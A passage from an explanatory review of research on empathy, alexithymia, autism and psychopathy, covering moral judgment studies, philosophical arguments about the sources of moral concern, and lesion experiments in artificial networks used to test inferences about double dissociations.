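where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>N</sub> are the proportions of autistic and non-autistic people with alexithymia, and δ is the number of points by which alexithymia lowers the score. Here the gap is (0.50 − 0.05) × 20 = 9. This is an example of confounding, in which a third factor makes two things look directly related. If the researchers had recruited groups in which half of each had alexithymia, both would have averaged 90. If autism itself also lowered scores by five points, the matched groups would still have differed by five.

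*Individuals with high levels of autistic traits* (Le, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared 84 students who had many autistic traits with 78 who had few. On the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, the group with many traits scored lower on perspective-taking (13.3 compared with 14.8) and higher on personal distress (13.0 compared with 10.4). After adjustment for alexithymia, the two groups' scores were almost the same (13.9 and 14.1 for perspective-taking, 11.8 and 11.7 for distress).

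But alexithymia did not explain all the differences. Adjusting for it reduced the gap in cognitive empathy on a second questionnaire from 7.1 points to 4.0, which was still significant. Students with many autistic traits were also worse at inferring a speaker's intentions in stories about accidentally tactless remarks, and adjusting for alexithymia did not reduce this difference. Adjusting for depression instead of alexithymia also made the gap in perspective-taking non-significant, so alexithymia may not be the only relevant trait that often accompanies autism.

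Adjustment also can't show what causes what. Growing up autistic might make it harder to learn to name one's emotions, for example if other people often misread them. Alexithymia would then be one way autism lowers empathy scores rather than a rival explanation, but the numbers in the table would be the same in either case.

Shah, Livingston and colleagues (2019), in *Trait Autism is a Better Predictor of Empathy than Alexithymia*, object that groups matched for alexithymia are unrepresentative. Because alexithymia is rare outside autism, matching requires an unusual non-autistic group, an unusual autistic group, or both. This objection matters for whether autistic people have less empathy on average, but it matters less for whether autism would reduce empathy in someone without alexithymia. The second question is more relevant to whether the two conditions affect separate abilities.

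### Evidence that autism lowers both kinds of empathy

In *Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism*, Kimmig, Burger and colleagues (2024) gave 34 autistic and 33 non-autistic adults short written descriptions of emotional situations. Participants rated how a friend or a stranger would feel in each situation (cognitive empathy) and how they themselves felt when imagining that person there (affective empathy). Both scores depended on how closely the ratings matched the average answers of 82 other non-autistic people.

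The autistic adults scored modestly lower on both kinds of empathy, whether they were thinking about friends or strangers. When they imagined themselves in the situations, their reactions also followed the average less closely, and this statistically explained both gaps. The finding fits the idea that people use their own emotions to understand and share those of others. But reacting unusually to a situation is different from being unable to identify the reaction, so the result does not show that alexithymia was responsible.

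In a larger study, *Empathy and Autism*, Brett, Preece and colleagues (2024) gave the Perth Empathy Scale to 239 autistic and 690 non-autistic people. The scale was designed to avoid figurative language, which may confuse some autistic respondents. One item on cognitive empathy reads "Just by seeing or hearing someone, I know if they are feeling sad". The matching item on affective empathy measures whether seeing or hearing a sad person makes the respondent feel sad too. The table shows the differences between the groups after adjustment for age and gender. It also includes an estimate of how many autistic participants scored above the non-autistic average, based on the unadjusted scores and assuming bell curves.

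| Type of empathy | Difference (*g*) | Autistic people above non-autistic average |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | −1.08 | 15% |
| Affective, positive emotions | −1.03 | 21% |
| Affective, negative emotions | −0.51 | 39% |

Autistic people also varied more in affective empathy than non-autistic people, so the averages describe many of them poorly. Brett and colleagues argue that this variation is characteristic of empathy in autism. Some respondents may share other people's emotions intensely and others hardly at all. The gap for negative emotions depended on age and was not significant among people over about 39.

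Alexithymia probably can't explain all of these differences. Under the formula above, it would have to lower cognitive empathy by 2.4 standard deviations to produce a gap of 1.08 by itself. That is much more than other studies suggest, although treating alexithymia as either present or absent makes the calculation crude. The smaller gap in sharing negative emotions would require an effect of 1.1 standard deviations, which is more plausible.

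These scores are also a problem for the claim that autism and psychopathy impair empathy in mirror-image ways. A double dissociation requires each group to have the larger deficit in one kind of empathy, but the autistic group in the Perth study had larger deficits in both kinds than Campos and colleagues found in people high in psychopathy. The comparison is rough because the studies used different measures and controls. When Jones and colleagues tested both groups in the same study, however, autistic boys reported more empathy for victims than boys with psychopathic tendencies did.

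### Comparing autistic traits with alexithymia

Shah and colleagues gave questionnaires to 306 adults from the general population, and then to a second sample of similar size, instead of comparing matched groups. The questionnaires measured alexithymia, both kinds of empathy, and autistic traits, which vary among people without a diagnosis. In the first sample, cognitive empathy correlated at −0.50 with autistic traits and at −0.44 with alexithymia.

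Because autistic traits and alexithymia also correlate with each other (0.46), the researchers used dominance analysis to compare their importance. This method averages how much of the variation in empathy each predictor explains alone and how much it adds to every combination of the others. A simplified version with only these two predictors can be calculated from the three correlations. In that version, autistic traits alone explain 25% of the variation in cognitive empathy and add 11 percentage points to what alexithymia explains, for an average of 18%. Alexithymia alone explains 19% and adds 6 points, for an average of 12%. Autistic traits also ranked first in the full analysis, in both samples.

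This result is a problem for the claim that alexithymia alone explains low empathy in autism, but mainly for cognitive empathy. Autistic traits also ranked first among predictors of affective empathy, but in the second sample neither they nor alexithymia explained as much as 1% of the variation. Among people with equal cognitive empathy, autistic traits had no association with affective empathy in the first sample and were associated with slightly more of it in the second. The study therefore gives little reason to think that autism itself makes people share feelings less. Questionnaires on autistic traits also ask about social skills and communication, and this overlap may inflate their link with cognitive empathy.

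The type of measure matters here, as it did in psychopathy. In *Empathic Accuracy and Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Young Adults*, McKenzie, Russell and colleagues (2021) gave a questionnaire and a video task to 29 autistic and 31 non-autistic people aged 16 to 25. On the questionnaire, the autistic group reported clearly less perspective-taking and empathic concern. But when they watched videos of people describing real experiences, they named the speaker's main emotion 78% of the time, compared with 84% in the other group, and the difference was not significant. They reported feeling the same emotion as the speaker 52% of the time, compared with 63%, which fell just short of significance. A larger study might have found real differences on the video task, but the autistic participants performed closer to their peers than their questionnaire answers suggested.

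Alexithymia did not explain the lower questionnaire scores in McKenzie's autistic group. But in a study of about 110 children aged 8 to 17, Raman and colleagues found that alexithymia accounted for most of the difference in perspective-taking between autistic and non-autistic children. Both alexithymia and autism contributed to the difference in recognizing emotions from faces. The studies are small and use different age groups, so neither result is conclusive.

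### More distress and slightly less concern

Researchers disagree about affective empathy partly because they combine two reactions, personal distress at others' suffering and empathic concern, that can change in opposite directions. *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured them separately in 713 Chinese university students. Students with more autistic traits reported more personal distress (*r* = 0.28) but slightly less empathic concern (*r* = −0.13). A study that averaged the two could find more affective empathy, less of it or no difference, depending on how it weighted them.

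Difficulty identifying one's feelings, one part of alexithymia, accounted for about a third of the link between autistic traits and distress. Wang and colleagues suggest that people who can't tell where a feeling comes from may experience someone else's upset as their own. Another part, a tendency to focus on external events rather than on feelings, accounted for about a fifth of the link between autistic traits and lower concern. All the data come from questionnaires that students filled in once, so they can't establish causes.

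McKenzie and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 51 studies that found a similar pattern. Autistic people reported more personal distress and less empathic concern than non-autistic people, but did about as well on experimental tasks of affective empathy. The difference in concern does not always appear. In Le and colleagues' study, students with many autistic traits scored 15.9 on empathic concern and those with few scored 16.1.

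High distress can make a person look indifferent. Someone who finds a friend's crying unbearable may leave the room to calm down, and the friend may take that as a lack of care. Autistic traits explained less than 2% of the variation in concern in Wang's sample, so the lower scores for concern are weak evidence of less care.

### Misunderstanding in both directions

Nearly all of this research measures how well autistic people understand others, most of whom are not autistic. The researcher Damian Milton argues that the difficulty is mutual, because autistic and non-autistic people have different experiences and ways of communicating. He calls this the "double empathy problem". If he is right, tests that use non-autistic people as the standard would record a mutual misunderstanding as a deficit in autistic people.

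Brett and colleagues cite a study by Edey and coworkers in which non-autistic people understood autistic people less well than they understood each other. This suggests that the difficulty does not belong only to autistic people. The Perth Empathy Scale does not specify whose emotions it means, so an autistic respondent may well answer with non-autistic people in mind. Brett and colleagues suggest testing the idea with a version that asks about autistic and non-autistic people separately.

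The scoring in Kimmig's study raises a similar concern because it compares answers with the non-autistic average. An autistic participant who would feel calm in a situation that embarrasses most people may assume that a friend would feel calm too. If the friend is also autistic, this may be correct, but it still lowers the participant's score. Most results held when the researchers repeated the analysis using the autistic group's own averages. But when they measured the size of participants' emotional responses rather than their consistency, the groups no longer differed significantly.

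Two-way misunderstanding is less likely to explain poor performance on false-belief stories, because working out where a girl will look for chocolate depends on what she has seen and hardly at all on how she expresses herself. The autistic boys in the study by Jones and colleagues had trouble with such stories. It therefore seems that some autistic people would have trouble working out what others believe even if everyone communicated as they do. By contrast, scores for reading and sharing emotions may depend much more on whose emotions the test uses.

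### Alexithymia in psychopathy

*No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) combined 72 articles covering 15,016 participants and found that people with psychopathic traits also tend to have more alexithymia. Wang and colleagues used the same questionnaires for alexithymia and empathy, which allows a rough comparison between psychopathic and autistic traits.

| Measure | Correlation with psychopathic traits | Correlation with autistic traits |
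|---|---|---|
| Alexithymia | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Empathic concern | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Personal distress | −0.14 | 0.28 |

Autistic and psychopathic traits are both associated with lower empathic concern, though the association is stronger for psychopathic traits. The two have opposite associations only with personal distress. The figures for autistic traits come from a single group of students, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere.

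Burghart, Sahm and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy*, tested whether alexithymia explains low empathy in psychopathy. Alexithymia accounted for about a quarter of the association between psychopathic traits and low empathy in 315 people from the community, and a little under half in 50 patients at a forensic hospital, which treats people who have committed crimes. The second figure is less reliable because the group was small and the patients answered some questions inconsistently.

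The results looked different when the researchers separated meanness, which includes cruelty and exploiting others, from impulsiveness and boldness. Meanness had the strongest association with low empathy in the community sample. Alexithymia accounted for only about 7% of that association, so most of it must have another explanation.

The review *Alexithymia as a Transdiagnostic Precursor to Empathy Abnormalities* argues that alexithymia, or difficulty perceiving one's own emotions, leads to problems with empathy across many diagnoses, partly through the insula. If so, the ability to perceive one's own emotions resembles the shared resource in the argument about double dissociation. Autistic people and people with psychopathy could both score low on affective empathy because they perceive their own emotions less well, without any damage to a part of the brain dedicated to empathy. Researchers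 who compare the two groups therefore need to measure alexithymia in both.

The same alexithymia score may also mean different things in autism and psychopathy. When someone reports on a questionnaire that he rarely knows what he is feeling, it is hard to tell whether he has strong emotions that he can't identify or few emotions to identify. The first fits the high distress that many autistic people report, and the second fits the shallow emotion typical of psychopathy.

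These scores also don't measure what people will do for others. Kimmig and colleagues note that lower empathy does not necessarily make people less helpful. They cite evidence that autistic people tend to divide resources fairly regardless of how close they are to the recipient. An autistic person who shares fairly with strangers and a callous person who exploits them could get the same score for affective empathy.

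## Moral judgment in people with impaired empathy

People with psychopathy have a reputation for not caring whether an act is wrong. If moral concern (care expressed in judgments of right and wrong) came from empathy alone, autistic people with low empathy should have trouble with moral judgment too. Psychologists have tested moral judgment in both groups with short stories about schoolyard rules, runaway trolleys and poisoned coffee.

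### Acts that stay wrong without a rule

The moral/conventional task, based on work that the psychologist Elliot Turiel began in the 1970s, tests whether people distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. A researcher describes one child who hits another and one who wears pajamas to school. Most people call both acts wrong. The researcher then asks whether each act would still be wrong if the principal had no rule against it, or if it happened at a school in another country. Most people say hitting would still be wrong but wearing pajamas would be fine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, most children draw this distinction by age four, and they usually explain that the moral wrongs hurt someone.

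In 1995 Blair gave the task to psychiatric patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* reports that they had trouble telling the two kinds of wrong apart. They mistakenly said that breaches of convention would be wrong even if someone in authority allowed them, but they did not dismiss hitting as a mere breach of the rules.

In 1996 Blair found that autistic children did draw the distinction, even those who failed false-belief tasks. Both results fitted his view that children learn what is wrong from their emotional response to a victim's distress, which doesn't require working out what the victim believes.

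*Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, 2010) raises two problems with the evidence on psychopathy. First, the adults answered questions about stories written for children. Second, adults with psychopathy called most acts forbidden, while young people with psychopathic tendencies called most acts permissible. It is unclear why a weak response to distress would cause opposite errors at different ages.

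### Why the response format changed the answer

A patient in a psychiatric hospital may call everything wrong because he wants the staff to think he has reformed. Suppose that some of the six acts below seem worse to such a patient than others. The scores are invented.

| Act | How bad it seems to him (0–10) | Asked about each act: "Wrong even if allowed?" | Told that exactly three are wrong even if allowed |
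|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting someone | 9 | Yes | Chooses it |
| Stealing | 8 | Yes | Chooses it |
| Breaking someone's toy | 7 | Yes | Chooses it |
| Wearing pajamas to school | 4 | Yes | Leaves it out |
| Chewing gum in class | 3 | Yes | Leaves it out |
| Talking without raising a hand | 2 | Yes | Leaves it out |

He gets three out of six when he judges each act separately and six out of six when he has to choose. He knows the same things in both cases, but having to choose stops him from calling every act wrong.

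In 2012, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl asked 109 offenders to sort acts into moral and conventional violations, and told them that half belonged in each category. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts. Blair's patients may therefore have known the difference and given the answers they thought would look best.

The new format may also have made the task too easy. *Psychopaths and blame* argues that knowing how many acts belong in each category helps people who can't rely on their own moral reactions. Intelligence accounted for 54% of the variation in the offenders' answers, perhaps because intelligent people can notice which acts others call immoral without sharing the judgment. Offenders who scored higher on the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as callousness and lack of remorse, sorted the acts less accurately, but this association didn't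 show up in the total score because it combines these traits with others.

Even a perfect score may not show moral concern. The philosopher Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his glass of water before drinking it. They tended to say that this, like hitting, would be wrong even if the hosts allowed it. Nichols concluded that the task picks out rules backed by strong feelings, including disgust. But when Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, 71% of participants thought the spitting affected other guests badly, and these participants were more likely to call it wrong despite the hosts' permission. Perceived harm may therefore explain the result better than disgust. Whichever explanation is right, someone can know that hitting is wrong everywhere and still not mind when people get hurt.

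### Harming one person to save several

Moral dilemmas are harder because every option has a bad consequence. In a well-known example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone flips a switch to divert it toward one person. In another version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people would flip the switch but refuse to push the man. Researchers call the switch an impersonal dilemma and the push a personal one. They call harming one person to save more people a "utilitarian" answer, after the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. People may give that answer for other reasons.

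In 2007 Koenigs and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) on both sides of the brain. The patients answered the impersonal dilemmas much as other people did, but they were more willing to accept directly harming someone to save others. As Cima and colleagues describe the result, the patients were not similarly willing to harm someone for selfish reasons.

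These patients probably did not care unusually strongly about the five people on the track, since other people with vmPFC damage did less than usual to help a stranger. A more common explanation is that they felt less aversion to harming the one person. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* reports that people without brain damage were also more likely to make utilitarian judgments if they had less empathic concern. But if the patients simply cared less about victims, we might expect them to accept harming others for selfish reasons more often too.

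Cima and colleagues suggest that emotions may affect how bad an act seems without determining whether people judge it to be bad. Suppose pushing the man counts as 10 points against the act for most people but only 6 for a patient. If saving five lives counts as 8 points in its favor, only the patient will push, but neither will push for a selfish benefit that counts as 3 points. A moderate loss of aversion could therefore change answers to some dilemmas and not others.

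Other brain damage can have the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) studied patients with damage on both sides of the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories. They accepted harm less often than healthy people did, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal. This suggests that answers to dilemmas depend partly on how upsetting people find the imagined scene. It hardly means that losing the hippocampus makes people more caring.

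Many researchers expected psychopathy to resemble vmPFC damage. Schneider and Koenigs recount in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that clinicians in the 1970s called the personality changes after damage to the lower prefrontal cortex "pseudopsychopathy". Cima and colleagues tested the comparison by giving 21 dilemmas to 14 offenders with psychopathy, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no criminal record. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that people with psychopathy know right from wrong but don't care.

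The evidence for both halves of that conclusion is weak. A comparison of 14 people with 35 would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. The offenders with psychopathy were also more willing than the other groups to accept harm in eight of the 11 personal dilemmas where it would benefit others, and people with vmPFC damage differ in the same direction. The dilemmas didn't measure care, so the claim that these offenders don't care rests on their crimes and emotional profile. But their crimes were not clearly worse than those of the other offenders. Of the offenders with psychopathy, 29% had committed murder, compared with 35% of the other offenders.

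The wording of the question may matter as well. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered both "Would you do it?" and "Is it acceptable?" Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more likely to say they would do the harm but no more likely to call it acceptable. This fits the idea of knowing without caring better than Cima and colleagues' results do. They asked offenders only what they would do and found no difference.

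The review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which researchers asked some participants what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results suggested that psychopathic traits are associated with differences in both personal standards and understanding of society's standards. Combining these traits into a total score may hide opposing effects. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, offenders' total psychopathy scores were unrelated to their moral decisions, but separate groups of psychopathic traits were related to those decisions in different ways.

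### Dilemmas in autism and alexithymia

Something similar may happen in autism. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments* (Patil, Melsbach and colleagues, 2016) compared 15 autistic adults, seven of whom had alexithymia, with 16 non-autistic adults, none of whom had it. The autistic group accepted personal harm about 12 percentage points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

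The researchers then examined autistic and alexithymic traits together. With age, gender and depression held constant, they found a relationship that in simplified form is

$$U = -0.70\,A + 0.84\,L$$

where *U* is willingness to accept personal harm, *A* is the level of autistic traits and *L* is the level of alexithymia, all in standard deviations from the average. Someone one standard deviation above average in autistic traits alone would score 0.70 below average on willingness to harm. Someone one standard deviation above average in both would score 0.14 above average, which is almost normal. An ordinary group average could therefore conceal two opposing influences.

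Patil and colleagues (2016) think that autistic traits increase personal distress, which makes people avoid harmful acts, while alexithymia reduces empathic concern for the person who would be harmed. Patil and Silani had already found the second pattern in *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (2014), which studied people selected for alexithymia rather than autism. But the 2016 estimates come from only 15 autistic people and could change substantially in a larger sample, and the link between alexithymia and lower empathic concern was only marginally significant.

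Brewer, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and Alexithymia on Judgments*, found a different pattern. They matched autistic and non-autistic people for alexithymia and asked how acceptable it would be to say various things that might upset or frighten someone. Alexithymia predicted non-autistic people's answers but not autistic people's, which suggests that the autistic participants relied less on their emotions in these judgments. The two studies used different questions, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they leave the role of alexithymia in autistic people's moral judgment uncertain.

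### Blame for accidents

A person can do harm without meaning to. In one story, Grace is touring a chemical plant and puts white powder from a container labeled "sugar" into her friend's coffee. The powder is poison, and the friend dies. In another version, the container is labeled "toxic" and Grace believes the label, but the powder is sugar and the friend is fine. To judge Grace, people have to combine what she believed with what happened.

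*Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012) compared how 20 prisoners with psychopathy and 25 without judged 48 such stories. The prisoners rated each act from 1 (morally forbidden) to 7 (morally acceptable).

| Type of act | With psychopathy | Without psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| No harm intended, none done | 6.17 | 6.02 |
| Harm done by accident | 4.63 | 3.84 |
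| Harm attempted, none done | 2.40 | 2.41 |
| Harm intended and done | 1.37 | 1.40 |

The groups differed noticeably only on accidents. When Grace meant no harm, a harmful outcome lowered the average rating by 2.2 points among prisoners without psychopathy (from 6.02 to 3.84) and by 1.5 points among those with it. When no harm resulted, a harmful intention lowered the rating by 3.6 points among prisoners without psychopathy and by 3.8 among those with it. Prisoners with psychopathy therefore gave about as much weight to intentions as the others did, but less to outcomes.

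Young and colleagues think this is because people with psychopathy respond less to a victim's suffering. Such a weakness should show most clearly in judgments of accidents, since nobody suffers in a failed attempt and almost everyone condemns deliberate harm anyway. However, the difference for accidents was borderline when tested alone, but the pattern across the four types of act was clearer (*p* = 0.02). A lenient rating is also not necessarily a mistake. Grace read the label, and many people would say after some thought that she did nothing wrong.

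Autistic people tend to differ in the other direction. Moran and colleagues (2011) used similar stories with autistic adults, who gave less weight to innocent intentions and judged accidental harm more harshly than non-autistic adults. Patil and colleagues list several studies with this result and one exception. The usual explanation is that autistic people have trouble keeping someone's innocent belief in mind when the outcome is upsetting. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* supports the link with theory of mind outside autism, because adolescents living in institutions also judged accidents harshly, especially those with poorer theory of mind.

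Strong emotion could contribute too. The autistic adults Patil and colleagues tested found every kind of story more emotionally arousing, including stories with no moral content. Someone very upset by a death may blame Grace more, even if they understand that she thought the powder was sugar. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to measure both distress and theory of mind in the people who judge the accidents.

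Together, these studies come closer to a double dissociation than the studies on dilemmas do. Psychopathy seems to reduce the weight people give to a victim's suffering, while autism seems to reduce the weight they give to an innocent belief. But these findings come from separate studies with different comparison groups.

### Kennett's argument from autism

Philosophers have used psychopathy and autism to revisit an old dispute about whether morality comes from feeling or reason. David Hume thought that it depends on sympathy, the capacity to receive and respond to other people's feelings. Immanuel Kant thought that reason requires people to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. Kennett, in *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), argues that autism supports Kant. Her argument runs as follows:

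1. People with psychopathy lack moral concern.
2. The usual explanation is that they lack empathy.
3. Autistic people also have impaired empathy.
4. Many autistic people nevertheless have moral concern.
5. So impaired empathy can't explain the lack of moral concern in psychopathy, and moral concern must rest on something else.

Kennett finds a basis for moral judgment other than empathy in "reverence for reason". *Caring and Empathy* (Driver, 2010) quotes her as writing that autistic people can realize that others' interests are "reason-giving in the same way as one's own", even if they may have great difficulty working out what those interests are. Kennett thinks that people with psychopathy don't recognize such reasons at all.

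Kennett's argument that moral concern doesn't require empathy depends on the claims about autism. If some autistic people have moral concern without empathy, then empathy isn't necessary for it, whatever is true of psychopathy. The comparison with psychopathy matters for Kennett's further claim that responsiveness to reasons explains the difference in moral concern between the two groups.

Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, objects that Kennett treats cognitive and affective empathy as one ability. Bollard describes an autistic 14-year-old who left his family in a Mexican border town and walked ten miles back to their hotel, not realizing that they would worry. His behavior looks like a failure to understand other people rather than indifference to them.

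Bollard also cites an experiment by Marian Sigman and colleagues in which parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice their parents' distress. When the distress was obvious enough for them to notice, they responded emotionally and offered comfort as often as the other children did.

If autism mainly impairs cognitive empathy, Kennett's argument shows only that people can have moral concern despite poor perspective-taking. Blair's 1996 study supports that conclusion because the autistic children in it passed the task, though the task measures moral judgment more directly than concern. Moral concern might still require affective empathy, which psychopathy tends to reduce.

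But Bollard's division is too simple, because many autistic people report sharing others' feelings less than usual, especially if they have alexithymia. These people could best test Kennett's claim, since some of them may have little empathy of either kind. In Brewer's study, alexithymia didn't predict what autistic people judged acceptable, which gives the claim some support. In Patil's study, alexithymia was associated with more willingness to harm, which counts against the claim. Neither study included people with no affective empathy. Even if adults can have moral concern without affective empathy, children may need it to develop that concern.

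### Other sources of moral concern

The claim that autistic people have moral concern is also open to dispute. The philosopher Michael Slote suspects that some of Kennett's examples show a wish to please others or fit in. The moral/conventional task gives some evidence against this, because autistic children say that hitting would be wrong even if an adult allowed it. But Patil and colleagues report that autistic people tend to justify such answers by citing rules, while other people cite the victim's suffering. An autistic child may have learned "never hit anyone" as a rule without exceptions.

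Following rules doesn't necessarily mean that someone lacks moral concern. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* argues that applying moral rules consistently can protect autistic people from the questionable standards of those around them. For example, someone may refuse to join colleagues in bullying a newcomer because he believes bullying is wrong, even if he doesn't notice how the newcomer feels. Whether he also cares about the newcomer depends on why he accepts the rule.

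In *Varieties of moral agency*, McGeer (2008) thinks that moral concern has several sources. According to Driver, these are compassion for others, concern for one's place in society, and concern for one's place in a larger cosmic order. Many autistic people have a strong desire for order, which could give moral rules emotional force even when compassion plays little part. On this view, Kennett is right that moral concern doesn't require empathy but wrong that, without empathy, it comes from reason rather than feeling. It would also be a mistake to look for a single part of the brain that produces moral concern.

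In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), Nichols offers a different explanation, a "concern mechanism" that motivates a person to help when they recognize that someone else is in distress. It requires only a little mind-reading. A child has to recognize that a playmate is hurt, but doesn't have to imagine being her or work out her beliefs. Such a mechanism could work in autistic children who fail false-belief tasks and work poorly in people with psychopathy who pass them. This fits Sigman's experiment well. It is harder to reconcile with Patil's findings in adults if autism and alexithymia affect personal distress and empathic concern in opposite ways, because a single mechanism would be too simple.

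Like Batson, Driver thinks that people can care about others without catching their emotions. A doctor deciding which casualties to treat first may have to suppress her reactions to their pain so that she isn't too overwhelmed to help, but she still cares whether they live. Driver adds that moral agents have to reflect on their feelings, for example by noticing that they favor people close to them and correcting for it. She thinks autistic people can do this even when they lack information about what others need.

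The claim that people with psychopathy lack moral concern is partly true by definition, because the Psychopathy Checklist counts callousness and lack of remorse toward the diagnosis. Moral judgment tasks add little support, because people with psychopathy mostly give ordinary answers, with a few differences, though a person can give an ordinary answer without caring about anyone in the story.

Kennett's claim about reason has the least support. In the study by Young and colleagues, prisoners with and without psychopathy both had an average estimated IQ of about 102. Young and colleagues also cite evidence that people with psychopathy reason less well about social contracts and precautions, but this difficulty is specific and could have emotional causes. Patil and colleagues found that autistic people with better nonverbal reasoning tended to be less willing to harm someone, while non-autistic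 people with better nonverbal reasoning tended to be more willing. This suggests that some autistic people use reasoning to compensate for difficulties with social intuition. However, solving nonverbal puzzles well is different from treating another person's interests as a reason to act.

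## Lesions in artificial networks

Theories about what a damaged brain area does are hard to check because nobody knows the brain's full wiring. In an artificial network, researchers can list every connection, remove any group of them, measure what fails, and then restore the network and try again. They can therefore test whether the usual inference from selective deficits to separate parts is correct.

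### Opposite reading deficits in one network

After brain damage, a patient known as PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Another patient, CAV, could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones. Each outscored the other on one kind of word, so a single shared resource can't explain both patients. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, examined the same pattern in a damaged network that had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words, although the patients' scores might suggest that the brain has such parts.

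The network, which Plaut built with Tim Shallice, learned to pronounce 40 written words by way of their meanings. Half were concrete and half abstract, with similar spellings, such as "tart" and "tact". It worked in four steps:

1. Input units represented the letters of the word.
2. The input units activated ten hidden units, which in turn activated some of 98 units representing features of meaning, such as being hard or being made of wood.
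3. Ten "clean-up" units received this pattern of features and sent signals back, which pulled a rough pattern toward the exact meaning of a known word.
4. The second half of the network turned the meaning into sounds.

Plaut and Shallice removed randomly chosen connections from one site at a time and repeated this 50 times for each site and level of damage. The table shows average results for two of the lesions.

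| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 20% of those from letters to hidden units | 53% | 25% |
| 70% of those from meaning to clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

The cause was the number of features each word had. "Rope" has a size, a shape, a material and several uses, while "fact" has few features. Words with many features activated the clean-up units strongly, so when damage to the letter connections garbled a word's meaning, these units could often repair "rope" but helped less with "fact". Severe damage to the clean-up connections removed the support that concrete words relied on, but the direct route from letters to meaning was still enough for many abstract words. Milder damage to the clean-up connections affected both kinds of word about equally.

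Both sites helped the network read more than one kind of word. Every word used the letter connections, and severe damage to the clean-up site still made the network misread more than half of the abstract words.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts this explanation but thinks the dispute is mostly about the word "module". The two sites contribute to the two kinds of word in different proportions, and some researchers would call them modules for that reason. In Bullinaria's work with Nick Chater, networks that spread each task evenly over many units produced only single dissociations. A reliable double dissociation may therefore show that a network divides up its work somehow. But Plaut's network divided it between forming a first estimate of a word's meaning and correcting that estimate, and a researcher with only the reading scores would probably have inferred a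 different division.

### Opposite deficits from the same site

In *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) used a simpler network, with one set of connections from letters to meaning and another among the units for meaning. They trained ten versions and made ten copies of each to get 100 simulated patients. Damage to the letter connections usually harmed abstract words more than concrete ones, but at every level of damage some patients showed the opposite. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always harmed concrete words more.

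Malharin and colleagues count the first result as a double dissociation from damage to a single site. Their standard is lenient, because they counted a patient as worse at concrete words however small the difference. Even so, random variation can produce opposite deficits. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that apparent double dissociations in a network with one mechanism are just the two tails of a bell curve.

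Suppose damage lowers two abilities equally on average, but the difference between a patient's two scores varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 points. Among 100 patients, about five will have a gap of at least 20 points, some in each direction. A researcher who describes only the most extreme patient in each direction will seem to have found a double dissociation. This could realistically happen because, as Bullinaria notes, the patients with the clearest dissociations become the best known. Plaut also warns against relying on single cases, because lesions of the same size had different effects in his network.

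The problem is worse in small networks, where losing one hidden unit can change the network's answers drastically, as if that unit were a module of its own. Bullinaria found that these effects disappeared in larger networks, but avoiding them could take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required.

Damage can still rule out theories. A patient known as WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Bullinaria's networks with a single route from spelling to sound could not reproduce this deficit, so WB is evidence against single-route theories. The networks could reproduce a different reading disorder, in which patients lose irregular words such as "pint". Regular words survive more damage because the network learns them from many examples that reinforce each other. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) likewise argue that the behavior of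 damaged systems can constrain theories, even those with blurred boundaries between modules. Chater thinks each case has to be judged on its merits, alongside other evidence, because there is no general rule for inferring the structure of the mind from double dissociations.

### A transistor for Donkey Kong

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip ran the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran an early Atari games console. In a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors, the switches that do its computing, they disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

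Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 affected one or two games, and in some cases stopped only *Donkey Kong*. In a brain, a similar result might look like evidence of a region specific to *Donkey Kong*.

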